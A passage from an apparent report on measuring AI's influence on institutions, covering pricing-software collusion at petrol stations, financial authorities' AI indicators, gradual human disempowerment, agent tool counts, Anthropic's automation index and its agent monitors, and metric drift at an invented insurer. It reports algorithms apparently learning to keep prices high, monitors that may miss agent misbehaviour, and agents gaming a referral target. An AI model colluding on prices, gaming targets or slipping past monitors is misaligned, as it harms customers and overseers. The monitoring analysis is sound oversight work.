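The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from three behaviours that such software should change: how many times a day a station changes its price, how large the changes are, and how quickly it responds to a rival. For each behaviour, they used a statistical test to find the week with the clearest break from the station's earlier pattern. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the three breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30%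 of stations met this condition, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017.

Simply comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could mislead, because better managers might both buy software and earn higher margins. The researchers therefore predicted whether each station had adopted it from the share of its brand's stations that had. A brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper with training and subsidies, and its decision shouldn't depend on conditions at one station.

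| Stations | Change in margin after adoption |
| --- | --- |
| All adopters | +0.8 cents a litre, about 9% |
| Adopters with no competitor in their postcode | No significant change |
| Adopters with competitors | +0.9 cents a litre |
| Two-station markets, one adopts | No change |
| Two-station markets, both adopt | +3.2 cents a litre, about 38% |

Margins rose only where adopters had competitors, which suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand, stations without competitors should have gained as well. The version Assad and colleagues published in 2024 reports the same pattern for markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted the software.

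The increase in margins took about a year to appear. By then, in markets where both stations had adopted the software, they were more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, and the more expensive station was less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues infer that the algorithms had learned that a price cut wins no customers if the rival follows immediately. An evaluation six months after adoption would have found no effect on margins. A station owner could later see their own margin rise, but would need data from many markets to link the rise to the rival's software.

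The identification has several weak points. A station can change its pricing pattern for reasons other than new software, and the researchers had no list of the software's buyers to check against. The instrument would also fail if brands that promoted the software changed something else at the same time, such as general pricing strategy. A second instrument, local broadband quality, gave similar but somewhat larger estimates. Because the higher margins appear after a delay of about a year and the data end in December 2018, the increase is visible for only a few months in most markets.

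The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an earlier version of their paper, Assad and colleagues estimated a rise of 28%, instead of 38%, where both stations adopted. Clark and Ershov, two of the four researchers, write elsewhere that adoption "may have softened competition". The researchers know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company in the study. The pattern across markets is strong evidence that joint adoption matters, but weaker evidence that the algorithms learned to collude, because other theoretical work shows that competing algorithms can raise prices without collusion.

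Other industries could use the same design. Insurance regulators, for example, could group regions by how many local insurers use automated settlement and compare the share of owed money that claimants receive in each group.

### Identical agents that behave differently

Counting shared models assumes that agents with the same model act alike. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which whether they do depended on the type of AI. The simulated investors must decide whether to withdraw money from a fund. If the fund's investments do very badly, it fails whatever the investors do, and if the investments do very well, it survives even if everyone withdraws. In between, the fund survives only if enough of them stay, so each investor has to guess what the others will do.

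One group of investors used Q-learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error how much each action pays. They all withdrew together, even when the fund was strong. Withdrawing brought a small, certain payment, while staying sometimes brought nothing. Each loss lowered the algorithm's estimate of the value of staying, and an investor who always withdrew couldn't learn that staying had become safe.

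The other investors were language models, and they never withdrew from a strong fund. In the middle range they disagreed, although they were identical and had the same instructions, because the instructions gave them no reason to prefer one guess about the others over another. When each received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their beliefs became more similar and they acted together. The Q-learning investors ignored this information. *Ex Machina* (2026), the working paper behind the article, concludes that the type of AI has a first-order effect on financial stability.

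The game is simplified, and real investment agents would differ in their tools and clients. It still shows that counting shared models can overstate or understate how similarly agents will act. Agents using identical language models may disagree, and giving each agent different information can make them act alike. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) adds that choices that protect each agent can produce a collective failure, so testing agents one at a time isn't enough.

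### What financial authorities collect

Financial authorities have begun to monitor AI across institutions, but so far they mostly measure adoption. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on 28 survey responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. It proposes indicators for several purposes, including these three:

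| Purpose | Examples of indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Adoption | Share of institutions that use AI, by use, type of model and size; job postings and patents as proxies |
| Dependence on suppliers | Number of critical services that rely on one provider; number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations use outside AI |
| Correlated behaviour | Number of institutions that use each widely available model; statistical links between AI adoption and price swings; how autonomously AI acts in key markets |

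All the indicators for correlated behaviour are proxies. The Board states that direct measures, such as stress tests or measures of how AI models interact, are not currently available. It also states that there is still little empirical evidence that AI has made markets move together. Only a few authorities collect data on the subject.

In Kohli's simulation, the first of these proxies would have been nearly useless for forecasting market-wide selling, though valuable for judging the damage from one faulty model. The second could reveal more, particularly when something interrupts AI use for everyone at once. The Board cites a working paper that links ChatGPT outages to trading volume, return variance and the gap between buying and selling prices. An outage is like a small natural experiment because its timing is usually unrelated to the market.

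The data are also hard to compare because authorities define AI differently. Firms also differ in how they classify an outside model they have modified, with some counting it as their own and others as a supplier's.

Authorities also collect the data too rarely. Fewer than half of those that responded do so every year, and none does so more often. An annual survey is enough to count the institutions using each model. But annual totals would take 13 years to reveal the correlation among the 100 insurers, which weekly totals would reveal in three months.

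## Measuring how much is decided by machines and how much by people

To find out whether people are losing influence over their institutions, researchers have to count decisions, and then check whether the people who still take part in them can change the result. Counting the institutions that use AI isn't enough, because a bank can use AI in every department and leave all its decisions to staff, or use it in one department and let it approve every loan.

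### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues give the main reason to measure this. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work and thought. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. This need for people is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. States that live mainly on oil revenue come closest, since they need their citizens' taxes less and can more easily ignore them.

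If AI takes over the work, firms and states depend less on people, and people become less able to steer them deliberately. A strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers. This can happen without anyone planning it, because each step toward automation is reasonable for whoever takes it. A firm that keeps people in charge of every purchase may lose to a faster competitor, and a state that keeps human administrators may fall behind a rival. Fixing one problem can also create another. Taxing AI profits to support people who have lost their wages protects their income, but it makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

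Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence and possibly extinction. They support the claim with reasoning about incentives and historical parallels, not with data showing that the process has begun. When they wrote, the best-known indicator, the share of American GDP that pays for labour, had stayed around 60% for over a century.

Wages alone may be a misleading indicator too. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for most of the transition as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

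### Which indicators exist today

The paper proposes indicators for each of the three systems but doesn't assess how feasible they are. The right-hand column below is a judgement based on the kinds of data that exist now.

| System | Proposed indicator | Can anyone compute it today? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP | Yes, from national accounts |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No, national accounts have no such category |
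| Economy | Share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes | Only inside a company that opens its records |
| Economy | Spending by AI without supervision | Partly: researchers can count payment tools, but not the money |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that AI created | Roughly, for text, by estimating the mixture of human and AI writing |
| Culture | How common and how deep relationships with AI are | Partly, from surveys and from companies' transcripts |
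| Culture | AI's ability to sway emotions or write persuasively | Yes, in experiments on one model at a time |
| State | Complexity of legislation | Yes, from published laws |
| State | AI's role in courts, policy-making and security | Partly for courts, hardly at all for security services |
| State | Whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes | No agreed measure |

The indicators that are easy to compute are also the most ambiguous. Laws can become longer and harder to read for reasons unrelated to AI, and labour's share of GDP can fall because of rents or monopolies. Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how a change in one system affects the others, for example through AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation. Today's data aren't good enough to do this well, because few lobbyists disclose which of their letters AI wrote.

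The paper leaves open how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence. An early attempt used transcripts of conversations with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that 57% of use was "augmentation", in which AI works together with a person, and 43% was "automation", in which it does the task directly. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026) later added a measure of how much autonomy people give Claude. Any AI company could compute such figures from its own transcripts. But the form of a conversation doesn't show how much influence the person keeps. Someone who passes drafts back and forth all afternoon may be accepting the model's opinion every time, and delegating the formatting of a bibliography gives up nothing of importance.

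### What 177,436 agent tools show

An agent can act only through its tools, so the tools that developers publish and download give some idea of what agents can decide and carry out. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to other software. A developer publishes an MCP server, a small program that offers agents one or more tools, such as one for reading a calendar and another for sending invitations.

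Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidate servers. Stein then removed duplicates, servers that no user had starred, entries that a language model judged not to be real servers, and servers without clearly described tools, leaving 19,388.

The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending money. Fourteen experts checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. They agreed with it less often, 72% of the time, on whether a server gives access to a narrow environment, such as one company's data, or a general one, such as the whole web.

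For 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, Stein could also obtain monthly downloads from two public software registries.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| The same, for tools from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| New servers with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |
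| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

The growth in action tools came mainly from general ones that let an agent operate a web browser or a computer. This makes the indicator less informative over time, because downloads of a general tool don't show what it is used for. A tool for transferring cryptocurrency has one obvious use, but an agent with a browser can book a train or empty a bank account.

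The figures on AI help come from traces that coding agents leave in a project's history, such as a line that names the agent as co-author. Stein expects this method to miss a lot of AI help. It could also exaggerate the trend, because the detected share rises when developers switch from an assistant that leaves no trace to one that does, even if they rely on AI no more than before. A server counts if it has even one trace, so the 62% includes servers for which AI wrote a few lines as well as servers for which it wrote everything.

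The payment figures were part of a trial with the Bank of England and other UK financial authorities, which want early warning of agents that move money. Regulators worry particularly about cryptocurrency payments because these are hard to reverse and less closely supervised. The number of payment servers rose about 34-fold, from 47 to 1,578, while the number of MCP tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold, so payment servers seem to have grown roughly in line with tools overall. Stein suggests using the counts to decide whom to interview and which usage data to request, and they can't support much more than that.

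### What downloads don't show

A download shows that somebody installed a server, but not whether an agent ever called its tools, what the agent did with them, or whether a person approved each action. Many downloads are automatic, because a developer's set-up script may install the same server on every new virtual machine. The counts also leave out private tools, servers that run remotely, and the ready-made connectors inside chatbots. Stein therefore warns that the counts may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

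Converting server downloads into tool use adds a further distortion, because one download of a server counts as one use of every tool on it. If a server has 20 action tools and 5 perception tools, 80% of its recorded use is action, even if agents use it only to read data.

Stein also didn't track changes to individual servers. For servers created before October 2025, Stein used the tools listed on 1 October 2025, so a server that at first could only read files and later gained a tool to delete them counts as an action server from its first month. If many servers added action tools later, the true share of action tools in 2024 was below 27% and the real rise was steeper.

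The direction of the trend is still credible because the rise is large and also appears among tools from registered companies. Public tools can also be an early sign of what will reach ordinary users. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI built the same function into their chatbots four and eight months later. But Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how its operator configures it, not on which tools it has. Finding out whether a person or a machine makes the decisions requires looking inside the organisation that uses the agent.

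### Anthropic's index of automated research

In September 2026, Anthropic measured how the work of its own AI research was divided between AI and people. Its R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI does everything without a human). Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that AI "collaborates" at AL3, where it does large parts of a task under close human direction. It "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

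Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none of the work that the company measured had reached AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and arranged them in a hierarchy with 378 categories in the finest tier. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks in each category and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then assigned the level.

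Using one model family as worker, investigator and rater is a weakness. If Claude tends to overestimate its own contribution, a second copy will probably overestimate it too. Anthropic could check this by having staff rate a random sample of categories without seeing Claude's ratings, and by keeping the February and August records so later models can rate them again.

The 26% is also sensitive to small changes because it counts only work above a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the true level of automation is normally distributed across categories with a standard deviation of 0.4 levels, and that the rater rounds to the nearest level. A rise in the average from 2.57 to 3.24, two thirds of a level, would then lift the share at AL4 from 1% to 26%. If the rater became a tenth of a level more lenient, that share would rise to 35% with no change in the work. The average level would show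 a steadier trend than the share at AL4.

### Share of work and pace of progress

One would expect research to go faster as AI does more of it, but evidence for this was slower to arrive. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering about 1.6 times as fast but the overall pace of AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, put the company's speed-up at 1.5 times or more. By then the share of work that Claude led had grown more than 25-fold, but nobody had yet shown that the pace of progress had doubled.

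In November, the non-profit METR published an investigation based on internal data from Anthropic and interviews with its staff. thezvi, who finds the results alarming, writes in the blog commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The interval around that estimate is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

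Outsiders could argue that the pace was roughly constant, apart from one jump, because they saw only the models that Anthropic released. The acceleration became clear when METR included unreleased models. The outcome measure had apparently moved, but the public version left out the data that showed this.

A formula known as Amdahl's law relates the share of work to the overall pace. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes

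$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times as fast. A 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering gives 1.15 overall if engineering takes up about 35% of the time. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time at all, the pace would still rise only to 1/0.74 = 1.35 times the old one. So if METR's doubling is right, much of it must come from elsewhere, most likely from the far larger share of work in which Claude merely collaborates. The dates fit this reading, since METR's faster period began in October 2025 and Claude was still leading under 1% of the work the following February. (The formula treats research as a fixed list of jobs, whereas AI also lets staff run experiments that they would otherwise have skipped.)

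The share of work AI leads is therefore a poor predictor of how fast the work goes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the slowest step as Claude wrote more code at the company, as Amdahl's law would predict.

METR's finding is hard to check because Anthropic removed much of the report before publication, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research. He defended the removals, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company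 also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own staff. That would allow someone else to recompute the index.

### From share to influence

Neither the share nor the pace shows how much control people keep. A person can approve everything and decide nothing, or delegate nearly everything and stay in charge. Suppose the invented insurer could be run in two ways:

| Invented insurer | Handlers approve every claim | Agents settle most claims alone |
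| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims that a handler signs off | 100% | 5% |
| Time spent on each of these | 20 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Planted errors that handlers catch | 10% | 85% |
| Effect of a new rule, as a share of what managers ordered | 60% | 90% |

The first arrangement looks far safer when judged by the share of decisions with human approval, but every other row shows that people have more influence in the second.

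The last row comes from a test that any operator could run. Suppose 40% of eligible claimants get a hire car while their own is under repair, and managers decide that all of them should. They introduce the rule in half the regions, chosen at random. If the figure rises to 94% there and stays at 40% elsewhere, the managers got 54 of the 60 percentage points they ordered, or 90%. If similar orders two years later produce only 60% of the change ordered, people have lost influence, even if agents settle the same share of claims as before. The test can't show where the managers' wishes came from. If they adopted the rule because an AI analyst recommended it, perfect obedience by the agents is weak evidence of human control. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same problem in politics, where elected representatives might keep the final vote while asking AI which laws to pass and how to write them.

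Override rates are easier to interpret when the operator also knows how often people would have disagreed if they had decided first. Suppose the insurer's handlers value a random sample of claims without seeing the agents' amounts, and differ materially from the agents on 8% of them. When handlers see the agents' amounts first, they change only 2%. Some of that drop will come from handlers noticing that the agent was right, so a third person should value a few of the disputed claims. If the agents' amounts are no better than the handlers' own, the handlers are deferring too much.

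Anthropic's figures on supervising its research agents show how hard such numbers are to interpret. About 30,000 agents were at work at any moment in August, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. It blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. That low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most problems, and only tests with planted misbehaviour could show which. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human. The complete coverage is reassuring about supervision in general, but people do very little of the checking. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that the monitoring should also catch behaviour that develops gradually across many agents.

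### The cost of withdrawing a system

People also lose influence when switching a system off becomes too disruptive. This can happen while the share of automated decisions stays constant.

Suppose each handler at the invented insurer can settle 50 claims a week by hand, so settling all 10,000 would take 200 handlers. The insurer employs 24, enough for the 1,200 claims that agents refer. When the agents are new, another 126 former handlers still work in other departments and could return. Without the agents, the insurer could then settle 7,500 claims a week, and 2,500 would pile up. Two years later, only 26 of the former handlers remain, so the insurer could settle 2,500 claims a week, and 7,500 would pile up. If hiring and training replacements takes 12 weeks, the backlog would reach 30,000 claims when the agents are new and 90,000 two years later. The agents refer 12% of claims throughout,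 so counting decisions would not reveal the difference.

An operator can estimate from staff records how hard it would be to withdraw its agents, but a drill is more reliable. The insurer could turn off its agents for one type of claim for a day and see what happens. A small drill will make withdrawal look too easy, because handlers can get help from other teams, but changes from one drill to the next are still informative.

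Technology researchers call this problem lock-in. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, explains that a choice often becomes hard to reverse because of money already spent, organisational routines and the need to coordinate with others, more than because the technology is better. The need to coordinate also makes reversal cost a whole industry much more than the sum of its firms' own estimates, since each insurer may plan to hire claims handlers from its competitors, which they can't all do at once.

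### Resistance and adaptation

Jedlička mainly criticises the gradual scenarios, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues, like the philosopher Kasirzadeh in a related account, include only feedback that makes matters worse. The societies they describe slide towards disaster with hardly any organised opposition, although new technology has often provoked it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers at risk this time are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects several different paths instead of one worldwide decline, because institutions differ. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger protections for workers, while the Chinese state keeps tight control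 over companies and public debate.

The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes and protest, but mostly to explain why competition or an AI-equipped police force would overcome them. However, Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong resistance will be, and concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Resistance also requires people to notice the change, which is harder when every step is small.

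The dispute matters for measurement because early data fit both views. Let $m_t$ be the share of decisions that machines make in year $t$. Each year, organisations automate a fraction $a$ of the decisions people still make, and return a fraction $b$ of the automated ones to people:

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + a(1-m_t) - b\,m_t.$$

The share settles at $a/(a+b)$. With invented numbers, a start at 10% and $a$ = 20%, it develops as follows:

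| Returned to people each year, $b$ | After one year | After five years | In the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 28% | 71% | 100% |
| 5% | 27.5% | 63% | 80% |
| 20% | 26% | 47% | 50% |

After one year, a small change in definitions could hide the whole difference between a society that will hand every decision to machines and one that will stop halfway. It is therefore better to count shifts in each direction, from people to machines and back, than to track only the net share. Decisions return to people when a company withdraws a system, a law reserves a decision for a human, a union contract limits the use of AI, or customers pay extra to deal with a person. Many of these changes leave public records. Because countries may diverge, researchers should count shifts separately for each country.

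Publishing an indicator can also change it. Jedlička discusses how descriptions of society alter what people do, as when a rumour that a bank is failing causes the withdrawals that ruin it. Anthropic published its 26% five days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and IT之家 notes that the figures would be expected to change if companies coordinated a slowdown. A later fall in the index could then mean that the warning worked, and would not prove that the trend had never been a concern.

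## Finding the cause of a trend and deciding what to do

An alarm gives a direction and a rough date, but no cause. When the invented insurer's referral rate has fallen, its staff can look for the reason in this order:

1. The instrument. They relabel frozen records and check whether raters, labelling models or definitions have changed.
2. The mix of cases. They calculate how far the rate would have fallen if the agents had gone on treating each kind of claim as before.
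3. The change log. They look for releases, new instructions and price changes before the alarm. A slow trend starts well before anyone detects it, so they should search back at least to the week when the cumulative sum last stood at zero.
4. The system. They repeat the probe set and run an older version of the agents on current claims.
5. The people around it. They find out whether claimants, handlers or repair firms behave differently, for instance because overworked handlers have started to send referred claims back.

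The first three checks mostly use records that the insurer already has, and a mistake in any of them would distort the later ones. The remaining checks are still worth doing after one cause is found, because another cause may be offsetting it. At micro1, a stricter reviewer arrived in the same weeks as an improvement in the interview agent, and their effects nearly cancelled out.

### Splitting a change into mix and behaviour

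Suppose the insurer sorts its claims into simple and complex ones.

| Invented insurer | At first | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple claims, share of all claims | 80% | 82% |
| Simple claims that agents refer | 5% | 5% |
| Complex claims, share of all claims | 20% | 18% |
| Complex claims that agents refer | 40% | 38% |
| All claims that agents refer | 12% | 10.94% |

The overall rate has fallen by 1.06 percentage points. As before, $P(x)$ is the share of claims of kind $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the share of those that agents refer. Let $\Delta$ stand for the later value minus the first one, and a bar for the average of the two. Then

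$$\Delta A = \underbrace{\sum_x \Delta P(x)\,\bar\pi(x)}_{\text{mix}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x \bar P(x)\,\Delta\pi(x)}_{\text{behaviour}}.$$

The mix part is 2 × 5% − 2 × 39% = −0.68 points. The behaviour part is 81% × 0 + 19% × (−2) = −0.38 points. Of the 106 referrals a week that have disappeared, 68 went because fewer complex claims came in and 38 because agents kept more of the complex claims they received.

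Using the averages makes the two parts add up exactly to the total change. With the starting values instead, mix accounts for −0.70 and behaviour for −0.40, and the remaining +0.04 comes from mix and behaviour changing together.

Chance affects the behaviour part more than one might expect because that part depends on a smaller group. The difference in the complex referral rate between two weeks has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a fall of 2 points could easily be due to chance. Between two quarters, the standard error is 0.44 points, and the same fall is clearly larger than chance would explain.

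The split between mix and behaviour depends on how claims are categorised. Suppose half of the complex claims involve an injury, and agents refer 60% of those and 20% of the others, so they refer 40% of complex claims overall. If the injury share drops to 45%, the rate becomes 0.45 × 60% + 0.55 × 20% = 38%, and the −0.38 points attributed to behaviour are also due to mix. The opposite mistake can happen if the agents themselves decide which claims are complex. If they started calling difficult claims simple, a change in their behaviour would look like a change in the mix. The insurer should sort claims by a fixed rule that uses only facts known on arrival.

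It also has to store those facts with each record. At micro1, software jobs grew from 17% to 27% of interviews between March and May, while critical failures were rising. Zhang and Esposito say this shift may explain part of the rise, but they couldn't calculate how much because the recordings don't show which job each interview was for.

### Checking the dates

A match between a trend and an entry in a long change log is weak evidence of cause, because some change will usually have happened at about the right time. One safeguard is to repeat the analysis with a placebo date, when nothing relevant happened.

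Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches of interviews before each of micro1's three releases with the two batches after. The reliability index rose by 0.20 standard deviations around the 12 April release, didn't change around the 16 July release, and rose by 0.12 around the 29 July release. As a placebo, they used 23 April, when the model's vendor launched a new version that micro1 did not adopt, and the index changed by only 0.02. The placebo test worked less well for critical failures because its comparison shares some batches with the one for the 12 April release. Critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points around that release and by 4.0 around the placebo date. Because each comparison uses only four batches, Zhang and Esposito treat the results as rough magnitudes.

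The pattern across indicators can also point to a cause. The share of interviews with a fault in the conversation's structure fell from 63% to 23%, and the log shows that engineers had worked on this. Aspects with no entries in the log, such as how the agent handles interruptions, stayed flat. A change in the applicants would be unlikely to improve only the parts that engineers had worked on.

### Three designs that separate causes

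An operator that has kept an old version of its system can run it on current cases and record its decisions without carrying them out. If the insurer's old agents still referred 40% of complex claims, they would refer 0.82 × 5% + 0.18 × 40% = 11.30% of today's claims, or 1,130 a week, compared with the current agents' 1,094. If the old agents also refer about 1,094, the agents haven't changed and the complex claims have become easier, as in the injury example.

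One week is enough for this comparison, because both versions decide the same claims. Suppose they disagree on 100 claims, with the old version referring 68 of them and the new version referring the other 32. That gap of 36 is 3.6 standard deviations from an even split. A gap of 36 between the totals of two different weeks would be unremarkable, since chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 45. The design works best for single decisions, because if the old version would have asked a claimant for a different document, nobody knows what the claimant would have sent. The comparison also requires a copy of the old model, which a provider may have retired.

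For a future change, the operator can stagger the release. The insurer could randomly choose half of its regions to get an update now and give it to the other half twelve weeks later. If a difference between the halves appears after the first release and disappears after the second, the update is the likely cause, because storms and seasons affect both halves. Twelve weeks would be too short to detect some effects. For example, margins at German petrol stations took about a year to rise after the stations adopted pricing software.

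Comparison with an unaffected group also works for past changes. Suppose human handlers settle all of the insurer's commercial claims. The insurer used to pay 100% of what it owed on both these claims and the ones the agents now settle. It now pays 99% on commercial claims and 96.5% on the agents' claims. The estimated effect of the agents is −3.5 − (−1) = −2.5 percentage points. This assumes that both shares would have changed by the same amount without the agents, which the insurer can check against records from before it introduced them.

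All three designs have problems once the system has changed the people it deals with. In the earlier case, for example, slow disputes discourage claimants from contesting, and low offers could become common as a result.

- The old version may make just as many low offers on current claims, because it faces the same discouraged claimants. The comparison would point to the claimants as the cause, although the agents discouraged them.
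- A staggered release compares two versions among claimants whom earlier versions have already discouraged, so it can't measure that earlier effect. It also understates new effects that spread. If an update cuts payments by £10 in the regions that have it, and by £4 elsewhere because people hear that contesting is pointless, the comparison finds only £6.
- Commercial customers make a good comparison as long as they haven't heard the same stories. Many of them will also have a car or a home insured with the company.

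The insurer could test the suspected cause by going back to settling disputes within a week in half its regions, chosen at random. If more claimants contest decisions there than in the other regions, slow handling had been deterring them. If not, either the slowness was never the cause or people have lost trust for good, and the experiment can't show which.

### Setting response levels in advance

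A detector's limit helps to decide whether a change is real. How large a change calls for action is a separate question, and managers should answer it before there is an alarm, while nobody has a release date or a bonus to defend. For each indicator they can write down a level, a person, a deadline and an action. In the earlier underpayment example, the insurer pays claimants who are unlikely to contest less than others, relative to what it owes them, and the levels for that gap might look like this:

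| Average gap per claim | Who acts | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £10 | Monitoring team | Enlarges the sample and completes the five checks within two weeks |
| £18 | Head of claims | Starts a repair, and has handlers review a share of the offers |
| £30 | Chief executive | Stops agents from settling these claims until the repair is in place |

The £18 comes from a short calculation. If managers will tolerate a gap of at most $D$, the gap grows by $v$ a week, and it takes $m$ weeks to measure and $r$ weeks to repair, they have to act at

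$$L = D - v\,(m + r).$$

If the limit is £30, the gap grows by £1 a week, and measurement and repair take twelve weeks, work needs to start when the gap reaches £18. If it started at £30, the gap would reach £42 before the repair took effect. With 7,000 claimants affected each week, the total loss would be £6.3 million instead of £3.3 million.

The measurement has to be precise enough for the level. Handlers would need to value about 1,250 claims in each group for an £18 gap to equal three standard errors. With paired probes, about 100 pairs would be enough.

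The lowest level should be easy to reach, because a false alarm there takes up only some staff time. But it can't be too easy when an operator tracks many indicators, because the false positives can overwhelm engineers, as Shen, Tao and colleagues warn in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023). The highest level needs stronger evidence, since stopping the agents would hurt claimants who are waiting for money. It also needs a fallback, and Shen and colleagues cite a rule in the Canadian directive that requires contingency plans or backup systems in case an automated system becomes unavailable. The insurer's 24 handlers couldn't take on 7,000 claims a week, so the insurer couldn't carry out the response in the last row of the table without more staff.

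### Monitoring without repair

Zhang and Esposito prove in their model that evaluation has no gross value if the operator can't adjust repairs in response to it, however large or frequent the evaluations are. This applies both when the operator can't change the system at all and when it has committed to its repairs in advance. An insurer that installs whatever its supplier ships each quarter, and never asks for anything else, is an example of the second case.

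More repair capacity doesn't always make monitoring more valuable. Suppose one fault costs the insurer £50,000 a week and another costs £20,000. If engineers have time to fix only one and would otherwise have chosen the smaller fault, knowing which is larger saves £30,000 a week. If they could fix both for free, they would do so anyway, and the finding would be worth nothing. When repairs cost money, findings keep some value even with ample capacity, because they show which repairs are worth making.

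At micro1, evaluation findings arrived about every two weeks for five months, while the candidate-facing agent changed only three times. Critical failures rose for about six weeks after the April release before beginning to fall. Zhang and Esposito read this as a sign that repairs were in shorter supply than information, but add that a policy of bundling many fixes into a few releases would produce the same pattern. The change log contains no references to evaluation findings, so the paper can't show that monitoring led to any particular repair.

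The proof concerns the operator's own losses. Numbers that the operator can't or won't act on may still be useful to a regulator, a court or a customer choosing a supplier, if the operator has to disclose them.

### Accepting each small step

A preset level offers little protection if the team keeps moving the baseline. Suppose the insurer reviews its referral rate every quarter, treats any fall of less than 0.3 points as immaterial, and adopts the new rate as the next baseline. At 0.02 points a week, the rate falls by 0.26 points a quarter, which is within tolerance at every review. After three years, the rate has dropped from 12% to 8.9% without anyone deciding to lower it.

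Unlike an automatic rolling baseline, this one moves because people approve each step, and they may well have a reason each time. Some resets are legitimate, too. If the insurer sells more simple policies, holding it to 12% makes no sense. The decomposition offers a way to adjust for this without giving up the original standard. The insurer keeps the first period's rates for each kind of claim and applies them to the current mix:

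$$A^*_t = \sum_x P_t(x)\,\pi_0(x).$$

In the earlier example, this gives a referral rate of 11.30%. The agents actually refer 10.94%, so 0.36 percentage points of the fall need an explanation, and will still need one next quarter.

The insurer can also limit the total unexplained change since deployment. If managers may accept at most 1 point, the quarterly falls of 0.26 points exceed the limit in the fourth quarter, and the decision then goes to the board. The drift can still continue, but only if the board approves the whole change at once.

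### When people or systems earn rewards for an indicator

After an alarm, managers may want to tie a bonus to the indicator or add it to the agents' training reward. Goodhart's law then applies to the indicator too. Shen and colleagues point out that an adversary may game a given set of monitoring metrics, but ordinary incentives can also lead managers or agents to game them.

Suppose the insurer pays its operations team to keep the referral rate at 12%, and the agents' referrals of complex claims have fallen from 40% to 30%. The easiest way to hit the target is to have the agents refer 7.5% of simple claims instead of 5%. The overall rate is then 0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 30% = 12%, but every week 200 difficult claims no longer reach a handler and 200 easy ones take their place. This change is visible in the referral rates for each kind of claim, but not in the overall rate or the decomposition's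 totals, because the mix part is zero and the two changes in behaviour cancel out.

The same problem affects planted errors. Handlers who earn a bonus for each one they catch will learn what planted errors look like and may spend less time on the real ones.

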